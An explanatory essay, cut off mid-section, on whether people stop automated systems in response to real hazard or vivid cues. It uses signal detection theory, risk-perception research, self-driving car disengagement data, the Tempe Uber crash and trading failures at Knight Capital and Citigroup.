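# What makes people stop AI systems: real hazard or vivid cues

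## How to tell whether a stop decision followed the hazard

In human oversight, a person watches an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied on it for decades, and the European Union's AI Act now requires it for high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

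A stop (or halt) is a human decision to interrupt, take over from, override or switch off an automated system. Examples include a test driver grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car, a judge setting aside a computer's risk score, and a company suspending its own product.

Ideally, people stop an AI system because of the hazard, which is the probability and severity of the harm that would follow if the system carried on. They may instead be responding to salience, which is how strongly a cue draws attention or feeling, whatever it indicates about the hazard. Two test drivers could produce identical log entries by taking the wheel for these different reasons. One takes it because the car has not slowed for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The other takes it because a lorry is roaring along in the next lane, although the car is keeping a safe distance and would have continued to do so.

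### Four outcomes and one threshold

Whether a stop was right depends on what the system was about to do, which the supervisor could not see at the time. If continuing would have caused harm, stopping the system is a correct stop and letting it run is a missed stop. If continuing would have been harmless, stopping the system is a false stop and letting it run is a correct continuation.

A false stop can be the right decision, because a hazard is a probability. If a driver takes over whenever there is a one-in-ten chance of a collision, about nine in ten of those stops will be false, but the driver may still be right to take over every time.

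Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer picks a faint signal out of noise, makes this question precise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring the same way, with overseers gathering cues until the evidence warrants stepping in.

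The theory represents everything the supervisor sees at one moment as a single number, an impression of how bad things look. That number follows one bell curve in safe moments and another, with a higher average, in dangerous moments. The curves overlap because some safe moments look alarming and some dangerous ones look fine. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of 0 means that the supervisor cannot tell danger from safety.

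The supervisor also needs a stop threshold, the amount of evidence needed to stop the system. Lowering it turns some missed stops into correct ones and some correct continuations into false stops. Raising it does the reverse. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and the best one depends on how much harm each error does.

Carrying on risks the cost of a missed stop, and stopping risks the cost of a false one (each cost counted as the extra over having chosen correctly). So stopping is the better bet once the odds of danger exceed the cost of a false stop divided by the cost of a missed stop. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times likelier that evidence is under danger than under safety. Put those two statements together and the rule is to stop when the evidence is at least k times as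 likely under danger as under safety, where

k = (P(safe) / P(danger)) × (cost of a false stop / cost of a missed stop)

Take a system that is dangerous in 1 moment out of 1,000, with a missed stop 200 times as costly as a false one, and a supervisor whose d′ is 2. Then k is 999 divided by 200, or about 5. With bell curves of equal width, the evidence reaches that strength 1.8 standard deviations above the safe average (in general, at ln k/d′ + d′/2). About 58% of dangerous moments lie beyond that line, and so do 3.6% of safe ones. Over 100,000 moments the ideal supervisor's record looks like this:

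| | Danger (100 moments) | No danger (99,900 moments) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 58 correct stops | about 3,560 false stops |
| Carry on | 42 missed stops | about 96,340 correct continuations |

The precision of stops, meaning the share that prevented a real harm, is 1.6%. The supervisor makes about sixty false stops for every correct one, despite using the available evidence as well as anyone could.

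A supervisor whose stops are more often necessary can still do worse overall. Suppose the supervisor in this example stops only when confident enough that half of all stops will prove necessary. The threshold then has to rise to about 4.2 standard deviations, and the supervisor catches one or two of the 100 dangers. If a false stop counts as one unit of error and a missed danger as 200, this supervisor's errors total 19,700 units, compared with about 12,000 for the ideal supervisor and 20,000 for one who never stops. Getting better at telling danger from safety helps more than raising the threshold, but danger is so rare in this example that even a d′ of 3 yields 83 correct stops and about 2,090 false ones, a precision under 4%.

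How bad a supervisor considers a missed stop compared with a false one matters as much. The first supervisor considered a missed stop 200 times as bad. A second supervisor with the same eyesight who considers it 2,000 times as bad will stop about seven times as often. Neither is being emotional; they disagree about values, or perhaps about what a crash would do to the company. So neither a long list of false stops nor a difference between two people's stop rates shows that feeling has replaced judgment.

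(The model is a simplification. Real moments are not independent of one another, and d′ does not stay put over a shift: Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. The arithmetic about rare dangers survives these complications.)

### Varying the hazard and the vividness separately

Comparing stops might show whether a supervisor is responding to the hazard or to vivid cues, even if counting stops does not. The test has two parts. When only the vividness of the cue changes, a supervisor who follows the hazard stops equally often. When only the hazard changes, the same supervisor stops more often as the danger grows. Someone can pass one part and fail the other. For example, a driver who takes over more readily beside loud lorries than beside quiet ones, but far more readily still when either kind drifts towards the car, is responding to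 both the noise and the danger.

The worked example shows why it helps to compare stops in vivid and dull moments. Suppose half of all moments contain something vivid that is unrelated to danger. The supervisor's threshold drops by half a standard deviation in those moments and rises by the same amount in the dull ones. The supervisor now catches 57 dangers instead of 58, false stops rise to about 5,330, and precision falls from 1.6% to 1.1%. These totals don't show why performance fell, because a supervisor with a d′ of about 1.8 who ignored vividness could produce the same ones. But when the log is split by vividness, the vivid half contains nearly nine stops for every one in the dull half, even though the danger is equal in both.

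When people work with AI, their threshold for how much evidence they need can shift with little change in their overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI assistants that give the user a recommendation with assistants that help the user weigh hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but the recommendations led people to settle for less evidence, even if they had expertise in the subject. The hypothesis-driven assistants left the threshold about where it was without AI. The study did not test stop decisions, and the threshold shifted because of the tool's design, not a frightening cue. Still, an evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift, and the same limitation applies to evaluations of stop decisions.

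### What the log leaves out

Records from working systems rarely allow either half of the test. The first obstacle is that once the driver takes the wheel, nobody sees what the car would have done, so correct and false stops look the same in the log. In the example, an analyst would see roughly 3,600 stops and could not pick out the 58.

The bottom row of the table is also incomplete, because a missed stop is recorded only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the system. This usually happens after a crash. But a family that loses a benefit because of a faulty score may never learn why, and the missed stop then looks exactly like a correct decision to continue. An analyst who counts only recorded harms will therefore tend to overrate supervisors where harm is hard to notice or trace.

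Vividness and danger also tend to occur together, as when a pedestrian is close to the bumper. If drivers take over more often when pedestrians are close, they could be responding to the hazard or to their own alarm, and more data of the same kind will not show which.

Researchers can check whether a stop decision followed the hazard by simulating what the system would have done if nobody had stopped it. Google used this method, called counterfactual replay, on its test drivers' takeovers. Researchers can also plant the hazard themselves, so that they know the right answer in advance. One experiment did this by giving AI agents some faults with an outward sign and some without. Both methods take effort. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum say that checking whether oversight meets the law involves the same trade-off. Checklists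 are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources and have to cover many different settings.

Even a well-documented missed stop may have nothing to do with salience. The overseer may have excellent judgment but no working way to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues list other conditions that have to hold before a person can step in. The relevant cue may be hidden, arrive late, or be scattered across several systems. The overseer may lack the authority to stop the system, or stopping it may be too expensive or too damaging to someone's reputation.

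### How vividness gets into the judgment

Psychologists have described several routes by which a vivid cue could change a stop, and they act on different parts of the calculation.

Vivid cues can influence a stop decision by changing how likely people think harm is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They read out lists of 39 well-known names, for instance 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Asked whether the list held more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners picked the sex with the more famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. The famous names were easier to remember, but nothing in the experiment was frightening.

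In supervision, availability inflates P(danger) and so lowers k. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely, though they offer this as a familiar experience, not as data. They also cite experiments in which people judging whether a symptom goes with a disease looked at how often the two occurred together and paid little attention to cases where one was absent. A supervisor who learns this way uses only one of the four combinations of alarm and outcome, remembering the alarming moments that ended badly and forgetting the equally alarming ones that did not.

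Another line of research asked what makes a technology seem risky. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a review of work on emotion and risky choice, traces it to the psychologist Paul Slovic and several collaborators, who had people rate many hazards on many qualities. These qualities fell into two clusters. Dread combines a feeling of dread with a perceived lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that seem new, unobservable or unknown to science, or whose harm comes late. A later study by Holtgrave and Weber comes close to half of the two-way test. They accounted for the probabilities and outcomes of a range of financial, health and safety risks, and found that the dread qualities still helped to predict how risky people thought them.

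Dread, however, reflects some of the hazard as well as salience. Catastrophic potential is severity, so it belongs in the hazard. Lack of control arguably belongs there too, because a supervisor who won't get a second chance to step in should step in early.

Liking or disliking something can also affect how risky people think it is. Risky activities tend to be useful, because societies do not tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless, yet people rate the things they consider risky as having little benefit. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose that people base both ratings on an overall good or bad feeling about the thing, a shortcut called the affect heuristic.

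If feeling is the quicker way to judge a hazard, time pressure should strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Finucane and colleagues tested this by having 54 students rate 23 hazards, some under a time limit of about five seconds. Across students, the correlation between a hazard's perceived risk and its perceived benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and roughly zero without it. The effect was weaker within each student's own ratings, where the correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

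Their other study gave 213 students a paragraph about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. A paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though it gave no information about benefits. But across the study, a paragraph shifted the rating it was meant to change in only half of all attempts. Where it did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Finucane and colleagues add that neither study rules out deliberate reasoning. If the effect extends to supervision, people who have come to dislike a system will see more danger in the same behaviour than people who are fond of it, especially when they have only seconds to decide.

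Loewenstein and colleagues argue in their "risk as feelings" account that the fear people feel at the moment of decision can drive behaviour directly, even against their own assessment of the risk. Their example is a driver who skids on ice and mistakenly tries to stop by slamming on the brakes instead of steering into the skid.

A stop decision based on fear may not follow the hazard, because fear grows with the vividness of the imagined outcome and hardly at all with its probability. In several experiments, researchers measured people's heart rate and sweating during a countdown to a possible electric shock. Arousal was higher when the possible shock was stronger, but the stated chance of a shock made no difference unless it was zero.

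An experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, described in the review, gives the clearest numbers. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, they offered $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, they offered $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. They would therefore pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as the loss at 1%, but only a little more than half as much at 99%. The experiment is close to the two-way test because it varies both probability and vividness, but a shock and a lost $20 are different harms, and nobody can say that they were equally severe. Paying to avoid a harm is also different from stopping a machine. But if people's decisions to stop a system follow the same pattern as those payments, a supervisor who pictures a gruesome outcome will halt the system almost as readily at a 1% chance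 as at a 99% chance.

The same pattern also leads people to neglect hazards that are not vivid. Flood insurance is notoriously hard to sell, even at heavily subsidised prices, while people in another study would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from all possible causes, which include terrorism. We should therefore expect people to stop AI systems unnecessarily when cues are vivid and fail to stop hazardous ones when cues are dull, and these missed stops tend to go unrecorded.

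### When the feeling is right

The same literature contains a good counterargument, which is that feelings are often informative. Tversky and Kahneman say that availability is generally a valid clue to how often something happens, because frequent events are easier to recall. Loewenstein and colleagues report neuroscientific work suggesting that a threat outside the focus of attention can still reach the brain's fear circuitry by a fast, crude route. That would be a useful alarm for someone watching several screens.

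The best-known evidence comes from a card game devised by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues. Players drew from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them lost money overall. The other two paid only $50 a card but were safer. Healthy players learned to avoid the bad decks, and after some experience their skin conductance rose just before they drew from one. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not show this reaction. They understood the game and wanted to win, but they returned to the bad decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did, and often went bankrupt. Damasio concluded that good decisions require this bodily warning.

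Loewenstein and colleagues accept much of this but point out how much it depends on the decks. If the alarming decks were the profitable ones, the patients would beat the healthy players, whose fear would keep them away from the money. They suggest that something similar has happened outside the laboratory, where many employees kept their retirement savings in bonds and money market funds and missed the much higher long-term returns of shares. They also concede that brain damage may have impaired the patients' decisions in ways other than removing fear.

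A feeling is therefore another cue, and its value depends on how well it separates dangerous moments from safe ones in the job at hand. The swayed supervisor in the worked example set the threshold for stopping one standard deviation lower in vivid moments than in dull ones. This led to false stops because the vivid moments were no more dangerous. If danger had been about seven times as common in the vivid moments, the same gap would have been right.

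## Test drivers taking over from self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually have a trained driver behind the wheel who watches the car and takes over when something looks wrong. Engineers call the switch from autonomous to manual mode a disengagement. From 2014, California required companies with a testing permit to report their disengagements every year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports, which now cover more than a decade of disengagements.

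A company had to report a disengagement if the software detected a failure in the autonomous technology, or if the driver needed to take control immediately for safety. In a software-initiated disengagement, the car detects a fault, such as a broken connection between its main and backup systems, and signals the driver to take the wheel. The driver only responds to the signal. Waymo (2016), the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, measured an average reaction time of 0.90 seconds. Only a driver-initiated disengagement is a stop decision, because the driver judges that the car should not continue.

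The reports left out most takeovers. Waymo's cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. This produced many thousands of disengagements a year, and the company considered the vast majority routine. A driver might take over to make the ride more comfortable or to let traffic flow. The DMV wrote its rule to exclude such events, so the companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, and the public saw only those.

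### Google's replay of 69 takeovers

Google filed its first report at the end of 2015. Its cars had driven 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on California's public roads, with 341 reportable disengagements. The software triggered 272 of them, and drivers triggered the other 69 for safety reasons.

Google then replayed the 69 takeovers to see what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. In 13 of them (19%), the car would have made contact with something, including a traffic cone in two cases.

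Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), five Waymo employees, describe a later version of the method in detail in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings, and simulate the next few seconds. They use the software version that was running at the time, because engineers may have used the same event to improve newer versions. Then they compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the simulated path doesn't overlap any of the recorded ones, they count no contact.

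Paths can overlap in the replay even when there would have been no collision, because the recorded road users can't react to a car that behaves differently. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the driver takes over and resumes the original speed. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it because nobody had to brake in the recorded drive. When paths overlap, Schwall and colleagues replace the recording with a model of how a person would react, including a response time and limits on braking and steering, and check for contact again.

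Google called all 69 of its drivers' takeovers safety-significant, including the 56 that prevented no contact. Those 56 could be read as over-reactions, but contact is a narrow measure of danger, because a car that runs a red light at an empty junction avoids a collision only by luck. Google had also told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt. Waymo gave its drivers the same instruction the following year and wrote that its testing did not aim to minimise disengagements.

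So the drivers may simply have had a low stop threshold, as their employer wanted. That threshold was reasonable on these figures. With 13 contacts to 56 harmless outcomes, the takeovers were worth it on average if a needless one was less than about a quarter as bad as a contact. A few seconds of manual driving meets that condition, except perhaps when the contact is only with a cone.

The 19% figure doesn't show which reading is right, because replay estimates how dangerous each moment was but not how alarming it looked. Waymo's tables for 2016 don't help either, since they sort disengagements by cause, month and type of road.

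Google also built and ran the simulator and selected the events. The method leaves room for judgement, and fewer simulated contacts made Google's cars look better. In the 2020 version, the analysts use the reaction model only after they find an overlap, so it can remove contacts from the count but hardly ever add any. The model also produces only one response to each situation, although real people's response times vary enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Schwall and colleagues themselves call such simulations informative but not definitive.

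Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with a trained driver around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. In the simulations, 27 disengagements would have ended in contact without the driver. In two more cases, contact happened anyway, but the driver made it milder. Of these 29 simulated outcomes, 16 were too slight to injure anyone and five were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. The researchers expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

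Schwall and colleagues found simulated contact in less than 0.1% of disengagements. This figure isn't comparable to Google's 19% because the denominators differ. Google counted 69 takeovers that it considered necessary for safety, while Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of autonomous mode, including routine ones and those the software began. They found 27 contacts, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements that year. Neither percentage gives the precision of all the stops that drivers made out of concern for safety.

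Nearly all the contacts, real and simulated, involved a mistake or a traffic violation by somebody else. Late one night, a Waymo car met a vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane. In the replay, the Waymo car stops and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph, because the analysts assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If they had assumed a swerve, this takeover might have counted as a false stop. Oncoming headlights are a very vivid cue, and here they also meant danger. The cues were much less dramatic in four other cases, where somebody tried to pass the Waymo car on the right while it was slowing for a right turn with its signal on.

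### Why drivers take over

In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) used a language model to extract the causes of disengagements from reports covering 2014 to 2020. They sorted 9,511 disengagements by cause and initiator, and found that test drivers had initiated 7,761 of them (82%). They concluded that these drivers had either felt uncomfortable with what the car was doing or taken over as a precaution because they did not trust it enough.

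Zhang and colleagues' own counts fit that conclusion poorly. They attributed only 1,534 of the drivers' takeovers (20%) to the driver's own state, such as discomfort, and 5,493 (71%) to errors in the car's perception, planning, control or other systems. Most drivers were apparently reacting to something the car had got wrong, though not every error is dangerous. The researchers also left out Apple and Uber, whose reports kept repeating the same descriptions. One of Uber's entries reads, in full, "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion".

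Other samples have much lower shares of driver-initiated disengagements. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites a study by Boggs and colleagues in which people began 25% of disengagements, and a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016 in which people began about half. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe Boggs's study as finding that people began more disengagements than the software did. Before 2018, some companies did not clearly report who had begun a disengagement.

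The driver's share is a poor measure of nervousness anyway, because it also depends on how often the software fails. This is clear from the figures that Waymo gave for its first two reporting periods:

| | To November 2015 | December 2015 to November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles in California | 424,331 | 635,868 |
| Reportable disengagements | 341 | 124 |
| Begun by the software, per 1,000 miles | 0.64 | 0.07 |
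| Begun by the driver for safety, per 1,000 miles | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The share of switches to manual control that drivers initiated rose from 20% to about two thirds, although drivers took over slightly less often per mile. Their share rose only because the software handed over control far less often.

The wording of the reports does not help much either. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023, because companies generally filled in their own templates. In one template, the driver judges that the car is too close to the edge of its lane, and the remaining text is a standard description of dry roads and fair weather, so a reader cannot tell whether there was a lorry on the other side of the line.

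Interviews give a fuller picture of why people take over, although these were with customers rather than test drivers. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla users, recruited through online communities, why they switched off the car's driver assistance. Many of the reasons involved danger, such as expecting the system to fail or the car steering towards traffic in the next lane. But users also took over because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users, a passenger was uneasy, they were in a hurry, or they liked driving. Takeovers for these reasons may happen without either a real hazard or a frightening cue.

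### What makes a moment feel risky

In *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, He (2024) had 25 people experience automated motorway driving in a simulator while other vehicles merged in front of them or braked hard. Their perceived risk changed with the traffic conditions, and experienced drivers and men generally perceived less risk. After a high-risk encounter, people trusted the car less.

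He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, turned the feeling into a formula. They start from the idea that a situation feels risky to the extent that a collision would be hard to avoid. As *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) sets the model out, perceived risk at any moment is

R = A × W

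A is the difficulty of avoiding a collision, measured as the change in velocity the car would need to avoid it. To find A, the model checks whether a nearby vehicle is looming, meaning that it appears to grow in the driver's view as it would on a collision course. W is a weight that increases as a power of the car's speed, because faster crashes do more damage.

Both parts of the formula describe the hazard, with A roughly representing its probability and W its severity. He and colleagues tested the model on two datasets, one on merging traffic and one on avoiding obstacles, and it generally predicted people's perceived risk better than three competing models. In a later online survey with 105 traffic events, the distance to other road users and uncertainty about what they would do were especially important. So people's sense of risk on the road seems fairly sensible, and a driver who took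 over whenever the risk felt high would often be right to do so.

Perceived and objective risk differ in at least two ways. First, if experienced and inexperienced drivers rate the same merge differently, some of their ratings must be wrong, because the hazard is the same for everyone in the car. The second difference matters more for supervision. Distance, speed and looming indicate how hard a collision would be to avoid, but not whether the automation has detected the other vehicle and is about to brake. A car that has detected a lorry may therefore feel as risky as one that hasn't, until it slows down. Supervisors who rely on this feeling will sometimes stop a car that is already responding correctly, and they may also miss a fault when nothing is looming.

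(The Delft models predict ratings, not takeovers. A good fit shows that they capture what people feel, not that the feeling matches the chance of a crash.)

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied decisions as well as ratings in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*. They first had 315 people rate the outcomes of several driving choices from −10 to 10. In one scenario, the car reaches a junction and advises the driver whether to avoid a vehicle that may be coming from a blind spot. The average rating was 5.57 for avoiding a vehicle that was there, −3.96 for failing to avoid it, 2.77 for driving on when nothing was there, and 0.25 for an unnecessary avoidance.

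With no vehicle present, avoiding is rated 2.77 − 0.25 = 2.52 points worse than carrying on, and with a vehicle present, carrying on is rated 5.57 + 3.96 = 9.53 points worse than avoiding. These ratings imply that the driver should avoid once the chance of a vehicle exceeds 2.52 / (2.52 + 9.53), or about 21%. The driver should therefore carry on if the car gives an all-clear that is right 90% of the time, but ignore one that is right only 60% of the time. A threshold of 21% is much higher than "any doubt", perhaps because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to express how much worse a crash is than a delay.

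The researchers then put people in a driving simulator and compared their choices with the best ones according to these ratings. With no time limit, 54 participants took 3.5 seconds on average and scored 15.4% below the optimum. Another 54 had to decide within a fixed time, with a car that was right 90% of the time:

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
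| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

With less time, people chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake and which route to take. In the collision task, they followed the car's advice more. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." The route choice was between a longer and a shorter road, with delays at stake rather than collisions, so the extra caution there suggests that time pressure alone can lower the threshold for caution, though it is debatable which route is the cautious one. This would fit Finucane's finding that time pressure strengthens the influence of feeling on judgments of risk.

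Unlike drivers in a real takeover, participants pressed keys instead of steering or braking, and they never saw the results of their decisions. The researchers varied the time available but not the vividness of the danger. They based their optimum on what other people said they valued rather than on harm.

In a follow-up with eight people, Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested warning beeps. Participants reached 79% of the best possible score when the beeps sounded only in the kinds of situation where people had previously decided badly, 40.5% when the beeps sounded every time, and 29% when there were none. One participant said that continuous beeping would make drivers indifferent to it. Eight people are far too few to establish the size of the effect.

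### The missed stop in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly.

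The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Uber relied heavily on this one operator. The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and made the operator responsible for doing so. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It had stopped sending a second operator in the car, and it rarely checked what its operators were doing, although it had cameras pointing at them.

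The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the Uber crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture contributing. So the hazard was visible to somebody watching the road. The missed stop had little to do with how much evidence of danger the operator needed before intervening, because almost no evidence reached her for about five seconds.

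Salience matters here mainly because the road had to compete with a television show for the driver's attention. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route, and the uneventful road was less interesting than the show. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction of this kind a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that usually works.

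### Why California dropped the metric

In Tempe, the car drove itself for 19 minutes, and the driver did not take over until the last instant. A measure such as miles per disengagement would have counted those minutes in the car's favour, because a driver who is not watching doesn't intervene.

People still use miles per disengagement as a safety score. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used it in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* to argue that the self-driving company Nuro was not ready to launch a robotaxi service with Uber. In 2024, Nuro's cars drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements, an average of one every 2,044 miles. In 2025, they drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, an average of one every 646 miles.

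Nuro's cars may have become worse, but the company may also have tested them on harder streets, tried less mature software, or told its drivers to take over sooner. A small drop in the drivers' threshold for taking over would be enough to lower the score by as much as Nuro's fell. If the ideal supervisor in the earlier worked example lowers the threshold by 0.6 standard deviations, the supervisor stops the system about three times as often and catches 79 of the 100 dangers instead of 58. Testing would become safer even though the score fell. A company could also improve its score by telling its drivers to hold back, but they would then catch fewer dangers.

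Comparisons between companies have the same problem. By Consumer Watchdog's figures, Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo drove 19,234. But Zoox's average is based on only 20 disengagements, and nobody outside the companies knows whether their drivers took over for the same reasons. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

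On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that no longer require disengagement reports, and it announced the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it removed the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old reports included precautionary and routine interventions, and the DMV wanted data on how the cars performed instead of on "conservative safety practices".

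Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report collisions, miles driven, cases in which a driverless car gets stuck, and hard braking. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The data in the proposal also included the notices police can issue for traffic violations by the cars.

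Hard braking has a physical definition, so whether an event counts does not depend on how worried anyone was. Reports of system failures still involve judgement, because somebody has to decide what the driver was responding to. If a driver steers a functioning car away from someone coming down the wrong side of the road, the takeover no longer has to appear in the data. The DMV does not require replays of what would have happened without the takeover, which would show how many such takeovers had prevented a crash.

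## Stopping automated trading

Trading software can send thousands of orders in the second or two a test driver has to take the wheel, so trading firms and exchanges also use computers to interrupt trading automatically when a price, an order or a position passes a set limit. People still choose these limits, but they do so in advance, when they are calm and don't know the circumstances in which the limits will apply.

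Regulators have reconstructed several failures almost to the second, including what people saw before they stopped a system or failed to stop it. Because regulators investigate disasters, their reports show missed and late stops but contain almost no information on how often traders stop a system needlessly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty order router. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that a technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of that morning's orders carried a setting that switched it on. Knight accepted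 the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the original. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted the shares already traded, and nobody retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the original had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

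The first warning came well before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", which was close to a diagnosis. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The warning was badly placed, and automated emails are easy to ignore. It is unclear whether staff had learned to ignore them because too many harmless ones arrived on ordinary days.

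The second cue was harder to miss. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times as much. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

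Still, they knew early on that something was wrong. They had no guidance on when to disconnect the router. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there as well.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose that disconnecting the router for ten minutes unnecessarily would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business (an invented figure), while ten more minutes of faulty trading would have cost $100 million. Disconnecting would then have been the better choice if the chance of such a fault was above about 1%. Staff did not know the rate of loss at the time, but they hardly needed a diagnosis to judge that the chance was higher than that. They treated finding the cause as a condition for stopping, although they could have looked for it afterwards.

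A rule could have stopped the trading for Knight's staff. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault whatever its cause. One of Knight's trading groups did automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for only ever preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

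### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight's staff received a warning in a place where nobody looked. Ten years later, at Citigroup in London, the warnings appeared directly in front of the person who had made the mistake.

On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. This created an order to sell 349 different shares worth $444 billion in total.

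The trader checked the size of the basket, but used a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

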